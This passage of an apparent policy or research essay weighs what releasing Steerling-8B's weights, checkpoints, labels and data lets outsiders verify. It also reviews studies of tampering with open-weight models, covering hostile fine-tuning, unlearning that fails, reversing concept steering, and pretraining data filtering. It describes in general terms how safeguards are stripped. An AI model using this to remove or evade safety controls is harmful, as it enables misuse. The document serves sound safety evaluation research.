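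Releasing checkpoints from more stages of training lets researchers locate more precisely where a behavior arises. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven model lines, including Olmo 3 7B. Copies of a checkpoint played games against each other in which cooperating helps the group but a player can score higher in the short run by not cooperating. When the players could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point on average in the base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 11 points after the later stage of training. So most of the change was already present after the first step of post-training. A researcher with only the finished models would have seen the 11-point drop but could not have told how much each stage contributed to it.

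All these checkpoints come from the end of pretraining or later. Checkpoints from within pretraining would let researchers see when an ability or a concept first appears, but for Steerling-8B only Guide Labs has them. Madsen and colleagues compared the model after pretraining, after the final 150 billion tokens and after instruction tuning. The concept module's share of the token scores rose from 87.6% before instruction tuning to 89.3% after it. The penalty for overlap between known and discovered concepts fell from 1.907 after pretraining to 1.546 after the final 150 billion tokens, then rose to 2.863 after instruction tuning, which means that instruction tuning made the two kinds of concept harder to tell apart. Madsen and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that questions and answers in a chat express different concepts, whereas neighbouring passages in ordinary text tend to share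 them. Only the weights from the middle of these three points are public, so researchers outside Guide Labs can't investigate the change.

Guide Labs reports in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that larger models separate known from discovered concepts more cleanly, and that more training data brings each concept's direction closer to the meaning of its name. Training compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation among the company's checkpoints, while model size and data treated separately explained 62% to 94%. Anyone with the measurements could refit the scaling curves in an afternoon. Checking them properly would take the checkpoints, and the company hasn't announced a release of those.

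### Concept labels

Researchers studying a model built around named concepts have to ask whether the labels it learned from were good, which they don't have to ask about ordinary models. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes labelling a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. Guide Labs has not published those labels, but it has published labels for a different corpus. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) provides annotations for 10.18 billion tokens of educational web text, in about 95 million chunks, using 16,790 concepts.

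With these labels, people can search a corpus by topic, filter it, or see which ideas tend to occur together, none of which is possible through an API. It also helps to see how common each label is. In Monson's analysis, "matter-of-fact" covers 83.58% of the chunks and "Informational" covers 79.82%, so a reviewer learns very little from knowing that either was active, but thousands of other concepts are rare and specific.

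But these labels can't validate Steerling-8B directly, because Monson used an improved version of the labelling system and a separate list of concepts. A reviewer would want the labels for the model's own corpus for two reasons. The first is to check their quality. A language model rated the original concept labels 3.50 out of 5 on average for relevance to the text, while the smaller model that labelled the full corpus scored 2.94 on text it hadn't trained on. Guide Labs counts 2 as acceptable, so most of these labels pass, but they contain a lot of noise.

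The second is coverage of safety-relevant topics. Madsen and colleagues divide the known concepts into about 33,606 for content, 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for what they call alignment-relevant categories. Some content concepts will also matter for safety, since they include medicine and chemistry. Still, a reviewer deciding whether concept control can stop harmful answers should know what the eight alignment-relevant concepts are, how often they appear in the training text and how accurately the labelling model finds them.

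### Training data, or a searchable index of it

Researchers need the training text itself because naming a source such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, doesn't show which pages a developer kept. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues of C4, a filtered web corpus for training language models. Dodge's team found text from unexpected sources, benchmark questions that could inflate test scores, and filters that disproportionately removed writing associated with minorities. Researchers couldn't have reliably learned any of this by chatting with a model trained on C4.

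Guide Labs says Steerling's main data sources are an augmented version of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ and the Allen Institute's Dolmino Mix. Both original datasets are public, so outsiders can read much of the raw material, but they cannot see what Guide Labs added or exactly which chunks it used.

Developers can have good reasons for keeping a corpus private, including licences and the personal information in web text. A searchable index is a possible compromise, since an auditor could check whether the corpus contains a certain passage without downloading it all. The full numerical descriptions of Steerling's 11 billion chunks would take up about 45 terabytes, at 4,096 bytes each, but Madsen and colleagues compress each one to 64 bytes, producing an 808-gigabyte index that fits on an ordinary hard drive. When they searched for 1,000 chunks from the index, the right one was among the first ten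 results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression loses little, but the test was easy because every query had an exact match. Real queries come from text the model wrote, which usually won't have an exact match in the corpus.

The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace uses a simpler method, looking for word-for-word matches between an output and the training corpus. Anyone can confirm a match by reading it, but the tool misses documents that make the same point in other words. Steerling's search can find those documents, but the user has to judge whether the resemblance is meaningful. Neither kind of match proves that the document influenced the output.

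The first public Steerling package couldn't trace outputs to training data, and neither can version 0.1.2. In June 2026 the project's GitHub page still listed the feature for a future release. None of the titles of Guide Labs' blog posts up to 29 October 2026 announces a public version, although the company could have added one without announcing it. Plant and Guo show how users of Clarity, Guide Labs' invitation-only platform, can click on a chunk of output and see the most similar training text. So a user with a downloaded copy can inspect concepts but can't check the company's claims about tracing outputs to training data, one of the three abilities it advertised with the weights.

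### Training code

With training code, researchers can change one part of training and see how it affects the model. Islam and Zaman mention experiments by Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that removing duplicate passages from training text made language models repeat less of it from memory. Researchers can't run that experiment on a finished model, even by fine-tuning it on cleaner text, because the model has already seen the duplicates.

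For Steerling-8B, the equivalent experiment is to train matching models with and without the concept module, or with one of its losses removed. Guide Labs' package doesn't include training or fine-tuning code, and the company asks interested people to get in touch. But the technical report gives the architecture, the losses and many of the settings, and Monson's labelled corpus is public, so an outside group could write its own training code and repeat the comparison on a small scale. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10 billion tokens is enough for a model with around 500 million parameters. That would test whether the method works outside Guide Labs, though it wouldn't settle the question for a model with 8 billion parameters.

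Guide Labs itself relied on other developers' releases. Besides using the two datasets, it built the model that labelled its corpus on an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It also reproduced the published fine-tuning recipe of LLaDA, another diffusion language model, before adapting it for the instruction-tuned Steerling. A company that wants others to adopt its training method has a commercial reason to release its own work, but also one to keep its training code from competitors.

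### What later releases stop disclosing

A developer that documents one model well may say less about the next. Islam and Zaman examined 41 releases from 17 model families, 27 of them open-weight and 14 that also came with substantial access to training code and data. They used 24 yes-or-no criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led assessment of what AI developers disclose. The criteria cover how developers acquired and processed pretraining data, what the data contains, how much compute and which methods they used, and whether training data overlaps with test questions. ChatGPT first scored the releases from technical reports and other official documents. One author then checked every score against the sources, and the other reviewed them all again.

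The average score was 8.90 out of 24. Open-weight releases averaged 5.19 and scored at most 10, while the more open group averaged 16.07 and scored at least 14. The gap is partly due to how the groups are defined, because publishing code and data puts a release in the more open group and also earns points.

Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases from ten model families. The later release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. Across all pairs, later releases gained credit on 28 criteria and lost it on 38.

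| Family | Scores out of 24, from the earliest release to the latest |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |

The sources of training data are among the first details that developers stop disclosing. Meta's report on the first Llama named its data sources and gave the proportion of each. For Llama 2, Meta described them only broadly, and for Llama 3.1 it gave proportions for broad categories. Llama 3.1 regained three points for explaining how Meta processed its data, so the loss isn't visible in the total score. It also lost credit for disclosing the mix of languages and whether Meta trained on user data. Across all the families, criteria on data processing accounted for 13 of the 38 losses and those on compute for ten.

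Olmo 3 has the same total score as OLMo 2, but it gained three points and lost three. The institute disclosed more about web crawling, the mix of subjects and the hardware, and less about the compute used in the final training run, who provided it and which other models the new one depended on. Publishing the training data doesn't guarantee full marks for describing it, either. None of the 14 more open releases met the criterion for the mix of languages, although anyone could download the text and count how much is in each language. None of the 41 releases met the criterion for overlap between training data and tests, which makes their benchmark scores harder to interpret.

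Some lost points may reflect careless writing rather than greater secrecy, because Islam and Zaman gave a later model credit for earlier documents only if the developer explicitly said that the information still applied. Both reviewers also worked from the same initial coding, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had worked independently. I think the pattern is still strong enough to act on, especially since the remedy takes little work. For each new model, the developer could state which parts of the previous documentation still apply and which have changed.

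### Whether vetted access would be enough

Most of the studies above didn't need the weights to be public. Naboulsi needed twelve checkpoints, which the developers could in principle have supplied under an agreement, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 research partners. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued in 2023 that developers of the riskiest models could secure many of the benefits of openness by giving selected researchers and auditors deeper access while keeping the weights. This arrangement, known as structured access, can even provide more than a download does. For example, Clarity users can search Steerling's training data, which isn't possible with the public weights alone.

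Research is less independent when the company that built the model controls who can study it. The company can refuse or withdraw access, and may be slow to approve someone who suspects its central claim is wrong. Guide Labs invites people to Clarity and is looking for business partners, which is normal for a product but isn't a good way to select critics. It would help to have a neutral board decide who gets access, if developers agreed to follow its decisions.

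Public weights also make a study easier to replicate. Naboulsi used a language model with live web search to judge whether each citation was real. During the study its searches got worse, and it began to label some real works as fake, so Naboulsi treats the affected rates as upper bounds. Anyone can still put the same questions to the same models, because the question set is fixed and the models' weights are public, but nobody can restore the web search as it was that month. A study that relied on hosted models throughout would have this problem in every part, unless the developer promised to keep old versions running unchanged.

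Publishing a model's weights can save money for both the developer and researchers. With structured access, the developer has to vet applicants, run the servers and protect the weights, which is a burden for a small company. A published 8-billion-parameter model costs the developer almost nothing once somebody has downloaded it. For researchers, big experiments are cheaper on their own machines. Liu and colleagues ran 84 versions of their games on 21 checkpoints, with two lengths of visible history, five repeats and 200 rounds each, for a total of about 3.5 million rounds. At least two players made a decision in each round. If the models had been available only through structured access, the team would also have had to negotiate with more than half a dozen organisations.

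Three of the seven model lines couldn't have existed under the usual kind of structured access. In each, one organisation downloaded another's base model and post-trained it: the Allen Institute used Meta's Llama 3.1, Hugging Face used Mistral 7B, and Nvidia used one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer could let selected groups fine-tune a model on its servers, but it is hard to imagine one hosting a rival's product.

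So structured access looks like a reasonable substitute for releasing the weights when a few people want to study one model in depth, but a poor one for comparing many models or building new ones. For a model as weak as Steerling-8B, the argument for structured access depends on how much risk releasing the weights would add. Structured access suits the training-data index better, because an outside auditor could search the index on Guide Labs' servers without the company handing over text it may not have the right to share.

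### Who has checked Steerling's claims

Public weights let outsiders check a company's claims, but don't ensure that anyone will. An engineer at Classmethod ran Steerling-8B on a desktop machine in March 2026, and a developer going by cahlen fine-tuned it and published the result as *Steerling-8B Combined LoRA*. This work shows that people outside Guide Labs can use the weights, but it doesn't test the company's claims. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of the 84% figure, the steering scores or the fall in harmful answers from 80% to 29%, although a little-noticed paper could exist.

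Several things may have discouraged people. Guide Labs announced its technical report in June, more than three months after the weights, and until then outsiders had only blog posts. The first packages also didn't work directly with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to load models, though the GitHub page had a fix by June. An 8-billion-parameter model that trails Llama 3 8B on benchmarks may also attract little attention when far stronger open-weight models are available.

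The safety result is most worth repeating, and repeating it doesn't require the training data, the training code or more checkpoints. An outsider could already test concept suppression on the public weights, with harmless questions as well as harmful ones. They would also need Guide Labs' prompts, judging method and suppression settings to reproduce the 29% figure itself. The Model Openness Framework puts evaluation code and data in its middle class, ahead of the training corpus. For Steerling-8B, that code and data would probably fit in a few megabytes.

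## Testing whether safety controls survive modification

Repeating Guide Labs' safety test would show how well concept suppression works when someone uses it. But publishing the weights also gives the model to people who don't want to use suppression, and some of them will try to remove any safeguards the model has. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal state to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. How much work this takes depends largely on where the safeguard is.

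### Where the safeguard sits

| Location | Example | Once other people hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the weights | Filters on prompts and answers, account monitoring | They can run the model without it |
| The code that runs the model | Concept steering | They can leave it off or reverse it |
| Post-training | Refusals, unlearning | They can undo it with further training |
| Pretraining | Dangerous material missing from the training data | They have to teach the model what it never learned |

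Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published filter models that people can run alongside a downloaded language model. These filters help businesses that want a safe product, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the language model can trivially disable the filters.

Concept steering is no harder to escape, since a fresh download of Steerling-8B runs with no concepts suppressed.

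Post-training changes the weights, so every copy starts out with the refusals, but a little more training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning, which trains a model to go along with harmful requests, has consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of steps, where a step is one update to the weights calculated from a batch of examples. They report the same result for unlearning, a form of post-training meant to remove dangerous knowledge rather than the willingness to share it.

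Data filtering needs separate evidence because, if the dangerous material was never in the pretraining data, there is nothing to switch off or train away.

### What a tampering test has to specify

A claim that a model is tamper-resistant needs to specify the attacker, the tools and the time allowed. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) mentions a rating for safes that does this. Any household safe will open eventually, but a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools.

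Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a public toolkit for these tests, and used it on 21 open-weight models. They assume an attacker who has complete access to the weights and wants a model that will help with harmful requests and is still good at everything else. For each model, they ran nine types of tampering, tried 40 variations of each and kept the most harmful result. This makes sense because a real attacker can also try many times and needs only one success.

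Tests still need some limit on the attacker's effort. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker won't use a significant fraction of the computing power that pretraining took, since with that much they could train their own model without safeguards.

Hossain and colleagues asked each model harmful questions before and after tampering. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. They also gave each model part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and rejected any tampered copy that lost more than 10% of its original score, so a model that first got 45% right could fall to 40.5% and still count.

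When the researchers searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without this cap, one type of tampering lowered the model's exam score from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may agree to every request but answer most of them incorrectly. Relaxing the cap to 20% raised harmfulness scores further, so scores from studies with different caps aren't comparable.

The cap covers only what the attacker gives up. A defence can also make the model worse for every honest user before anyone attacks it. A good test therefore measures harmfulness and ability before and after tampering, and runs the same attack on an undefended model for comparison.

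### Reading a result table

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with ordinary unlearning, which scrambles the model's hidden states on dangerous text. It then goes through 750 rounds of practice. In each round, the developer fine-tunes temporary copies of the model as attackers would, for 64 steps, checks what they have recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks would achieve less. Training minimises:

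*λ*<sub>TR</sub> · *L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the original weights and attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss *L*<sub>TR</sub>, averaged over the simulated attacks, is high when an attacked copy is confident about what comes next in a dangerous text. The retain loss is high when the original model gets worse at ordinary text. The two *λ*s set the balance between these losses. A simpler tamper-resistance loss, which maximised the attacker's prediction error, disrupted only the first few steps of an attack before the attacker recovered.

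The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that cover expert knowledge somebody making a weapon would need, but not weapons instructions. The table gives the biosecurity results for Llama 3 8B Instruct as percentages of correct answers. RMU is an ordinary unlearning method.

| Defence | General knowledge, before tampering | Hazard questions, before tampering | Hazard questions, after tampering (average) |
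|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Before tampering, RMU and TAR look about equally good, since both bring the hazard score close to the level of guessing. RMU lowered the score by 39.3 points, but tampering restored 33.7 of them (86%). TAR lowered it by 42.4 points, and tampering restored only 7.1 (17%). However, TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points, nearly a third of its original margin over guessing, while RMU lowered it by 1.5.

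The last column is an average over 26 attacks, which can hide a failure. If 24 attacks left the hazard score at 33% and two raised it to 62%, the average would be 35.2%, the figure in the table, but an attacker who tried all 26 would have recovered most of the knowledge. These individual scores are invented, but Tamirisa and colleagues say that some types of fine-tuning worked better against TAR than others. The table also leaves out general knowledge after tampering, so it can't show how useful the attacked copies were.

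TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before tampering, the TAR model's conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

### What happened when other people ran the tests

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on TAR using the original team's code and published model. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, but the most successful run of each attack scored over 60% on the biosecurity questions, close to the undefended model, so the defence's earlier success had depended partly on chance. The defence also seemed to work mainly by destabilising the first few steps of fine-tuning, and ordinary changes to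 the training setup could get past it.

Qi and colleagues bypassed the defence in an earlier version of the TAR model without fine-tuning it. The model's score rose from about 25% to over 45% when they put the questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. The TAR team released a corrected version without this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.4% without the defence. The defended model was also more likely to answer other harmful requests, answering 32.2% of those on one test compared with 22.2% without the defence.

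The word "unlearning" also turned out to be misleading. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text it was supposed to remember, it regained most of its score on the biosecurity questions. Training on unrelated text shouldn't restore knowledge that a model has really lost, so the defence had only made the knowledge harder to reach.

Hossain and colleagues found the same weakness in other defences. All 21 of their models, including five with published defences, had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 after tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model, partly because it answered in the wrong format.

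Base models were also vulnerable to tampering. Post-trained Qwen3 models were somewhat harder to tamper with than their base versions, but post-trained Llama 3 models were easier, mostly because they wrote better answers once they complied. A low harmfulness score for an untampered base model can also be misleading. Mistral 7B's base version scored 0.31 before tampering, compared with 0.64 for its instruction-tuned version, probably because the base model was bad at following instructions of any kind.

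An attacker can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during training. Every defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a 0-to-1 scale. After the strongest attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 for harmfulness, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

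The average hides some variety, as these results from the strongest attack show. Vaccine, CTRAP and VAA are names of defences.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Ability | What the attacker ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 | A harmful model that works better than before |
| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 | A harmful model that is somewhat weaker |
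| VAA on Qwen3 8B | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 | A moderately harmful model that does little better than guessing |
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 | A model that stays mostly safe but was weak from the start |

CTRAP is meant to destroy the model's ability if somebody trains it to be harmful, but on Zephyr it lowered the attacked model's ability score by only 0.073. VAA did protect Zephyr, but the developer would have had to publish a much less able model than the undefended Zephyr, which scored 0.664. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, and Qi's results show that repeating an attack can change the score considerably. Chance could explain some of the individual scores, but it is unlikely to explain a rise in all 72 runs.

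Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers run the attacks, the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step can use many examples. At 16 examples per step, for instance, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. For TAR, though, both figures are in steps. The version that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but attacks of 1,000 steps broke it. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

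Even needing thousands of training steps might not deter attackers, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training examples could be harder, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

Few developers publish results of this kind. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and found hostile fine-tuning tests for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. They found no mention of training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it.

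### Weakening safeguards by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safeguards, though less than hostile training does. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after hostile tampering. A clinic that fine-tunes a chat model on its own letters could therefore weaken the model's refusals unintentionally. It might then share that version with other clinics, which would have no reason to suspect the change.

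Defences that fail against a determined attacker may still help here. The published defence CRL reduced the score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, although it made no difference to the average after hostile tampering. Hossain and colleagues also tuned another defence, Booster, against a much weaker attack that used less training and mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but every version they tried ended at 0.82 or higher after the full attack. A developer could reasonably use such a defence to prevent accidents, provided they don't advertise it as protection against misuse.

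Steerling-8B has no refusals for fine-tuning to remove, but even harmless fine-tuning could affect its concept controls. The directions behind the labels were learned together with the rest of the model, so the same direction may have a different effect after fine-tuning. This is a realistic worry because Guide Labs' instruction tuning made known and discovered concepts harder to tell apart. A simple check would be to fine-tune the model on harmless text and then repeat Guide Labs' safety test.

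### The gap between guarded and stripped models

How much it matters that people can remove safeguards depends on what the model can do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, and accuracy is its score on the WMDP questions. The safety gap is the difference in compliance times accuracy between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them.

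They measured the gap for Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests with their safeguards in place, and with up to 95% once the safeguards were removed. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. Meta's safety training had therefore made the models refuse more requests without reducing their knowledge. The table shows the effect on the gap under the simplifying assumption that both models comply with 5% of requests with safeguards and 95% without them.

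| Model | Accuracy | Guarded | Stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.028 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.043 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

The guarded scores are almost the same, so a developer who tested only the finished product would see little difference between the two models. Safety controls don't seem to be harder to remove from larger models. In a smaller experiment by Hossain and colleagues, Llama 3's harmfulness score after tampering was 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion.

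The formula is crude because a model that answered every question at random would score 0.25, and real misuse requires more than picking the right option from four. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at dangerous tasks than at the harmless questions in the test, in which case they have overestimated the danger. They studied only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and found a widening gap in both.

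The method of removing safeguards also affects how well the model performs afterward. Fine-tuning made the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights without training left the quality of the answers almost unchanged. Someone who tested only fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that removing safeguards always makes a model worse.

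### Steering controls in other people's hands

Most tampering tests involve changing the weights, but the conference paper *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is too narrow. People who run a model themselves can alter its prompts or internal state much more easily. Hossain and colleagues included one attack on the internal state, which had a fairly mild effect compared with hostile fine-tuning on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That attack required finding what to change in an ordinary model, whereas Steerling-8B comes with concept directions and software for steering along them.

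Leaving concept suppression off requires no training, doesn't reduce the model's abilities and removes all of the protection. In a tampering test, that is the worst possible result for a safeguard in a published model. Concept control is still useful when a company runs Steerling-8B for its customers, because the company can keep it on. But a reviewer deciding whether to publish the weights should use the 80% rate of harmful answers that Guide Labs measured without concept control, and use the 29% rate measured with it only to judge a hosted service.

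Someone could also reverse a control to amplify a dangerous concept. This may add less harm than expected in the base model. From a starting rate of 80%, the share of harmful answers could rise by at most 20 percentage points. Steering also can't supply facts the model never learned, and it tends to make the text worse. But it might make harmful answers more detailed or more persistent, which counting them wouldn't reveal.

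Reversal could matter more for a model that has learned to refuse. Guide Labs found that it could produce refusals by imposing a pattern of concept activations, which suggests that refusing corresponds to a recognisable pattern inside the model. If the company publishes the weights of its instruction-tuned version, testers should find out whether the concept controls make refusals easier to remove than in an ordinary model. If so, the labels would make the release less safe, even if they also make the model easier to understand.

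### Using labels to find and repair faults

Labels could also help people defend a model. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Steerling-8B and the new version starts giving dangerous advice about medicines. An engineer could run the same prompts through both versions, see which concepts had become more active in the new one, and suppress them while the team fixed the training data. With an ordinary model, the engineer would first have to train a tool to read its hidden states.

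This would work only if the labels still meant the same thing after fine-tuning, which is far from certain. Someone could also hide a change by training their copy to show normal concept activations while its answers got worse, because information can still reach the output through the residual. Labels are therefore more promising for finding accidental changes than for catching an attacker.

Repair also depends on who controls the modified copy. Hossain and colleagues set aside defences that fix a model after tampering, because these require control over the modified version, which the developer of an open-weight model lacks. The hospital and companies that offer other people's models on their own servers do have that control. Repair is harder for hosting sites, which already struggle to find uploaded models that break their rules, as Casper and colleagues note. Concept labels would help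 only with the few models that have them.

None of these tampering studies included Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs' own safety test didn't measure how much harm reversing the model's controls could do or how well its labels help with repairs. To measure the harm from reversal, researchers could compare steering, prompting and hostile fine-tuning on Steerling-8B, and try prompting and hostile fine-tuning on an ordinary base model of similar ability. Each attempt would have the same limits on effort and on how much ability the model could lose. To test whether the labels help with repairs, researchers could give two teams the same faulty copy, show the concept labels to only one of them, and record how long each team took to find the fault and whether its fix damaged anything else.

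## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during pretraining

Post-training and concept suppression act on a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Pretraining data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject before training begins, so the model learns little about it. EleutherAI's post *Deep Ignorance* gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb and so is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses.

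Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data suits a base model, which has no refusals to rely on. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate dangerous capability by multiplying compliance by accuracy. Filtering lowers accuracy, whereas refusal training lowers compliance. A filtered base model may still try to answer every dangerous question, so a test that only counts how often the model tries to answer could miss the benefit entirely. Anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to supply it through further training or in the prompt.

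The drawback is timing. Guide Labs could filter the data for a successor to Steerling-8B, but not for the model it has already published.

### From a topic to a filtered corpus

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that post, gives the fullest public account of a filter. The filter targets knowledge related to biological weapons. To define that topic, the researchers used 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP test had collected as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Another 66,360 papers, on general biology, served as examples of what to keep.

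The first screen checks each document against a list of technical terms. A language model picked out terms from the hazardous papers, and the team kept 6,178 that were more common in those papers than in general biology. Any document containing at least two of the terms goes on to the next stage. This screen takes almost no compute, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks.

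A small text classifier then scores each flagged document. Because hazardous knowledge on the web doesn't always look like a journal article, O'Brien and colleagues also trained the classifier on versions of the papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles. The developer sets a threshold and removes documents that score above it. In the last phase of training, a very cautious threshold removed about 5% of documents and a looser one about 2%.

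Filtering leaves less text to train on, which might make a model worse at everything. The team therefore trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. In one version, they also replaced the text removed from the last phase with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

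The last step is to check whether filtering weakened the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge of dozens of subjects. They separately tested school and college biology, where an imprecise filter would probably do the most damage. Building the filter and running it on the whole corpus took computing power equal to 0.83% of a training run.

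### How many harmless documents go too

A filter's recall is the share of dangerous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of removed documents that were dangerous. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous. A word list flags 84,000 documents, including 98% of the dangerous ones. A classifier then checks the flagged documents, removing 95% of the dangerous ones and keeping 90% of the harmless ones.

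| Invented example | Word list alone | Word list, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents removed | 9,800 | 9,310 |
| Dangerous documents missed | 200 | 690 |
| Harmless documents lost | 74,200 | 7,420 |
| Recall | 98% | 93% |
| Precision | 12% | 56% |

The classifier keeps 90% of the harmless documents that the word list would have removed, but it lets through more than three times as many dangerous ones. The better choice depends on how much a model can learn from 690 documents.

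O'Brien and colleagues report 98% recall and 44% precision for their actual word list. The 44% overstates the list's precision on web text, because more than a third of the documents in that test were hazardous, a far larger share than on the web. A language model classified only about 11% of some 75,000 web documents flagged by the list as hazardous. Used alone, the list removed 8.42% of some 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million. If the sample was typical, around 30 million of those were harmless.

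### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but many of these could be guessed. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, for example. So they dropped the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

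| Filter | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, harder version | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, perhaps because they had learned tricks for this kind of question, so they were not completely ignorant. General ability hardly changed, and the models trained with two of the three filters scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model.

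The team then trained the models on the hazardous papers themselves. The filtered models resisted this attack for its full 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the defences added after pretraining could withstand. Training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal state when it processes dangerous text.

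The attack still took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text is the bigger obstacle for an attacker, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. They also did not publish the documents their filter had removed. Those documents would make a convenient training set for an attacker, so a developer who wants a fully open release has to choose between publishing them and keeping them from attackers.

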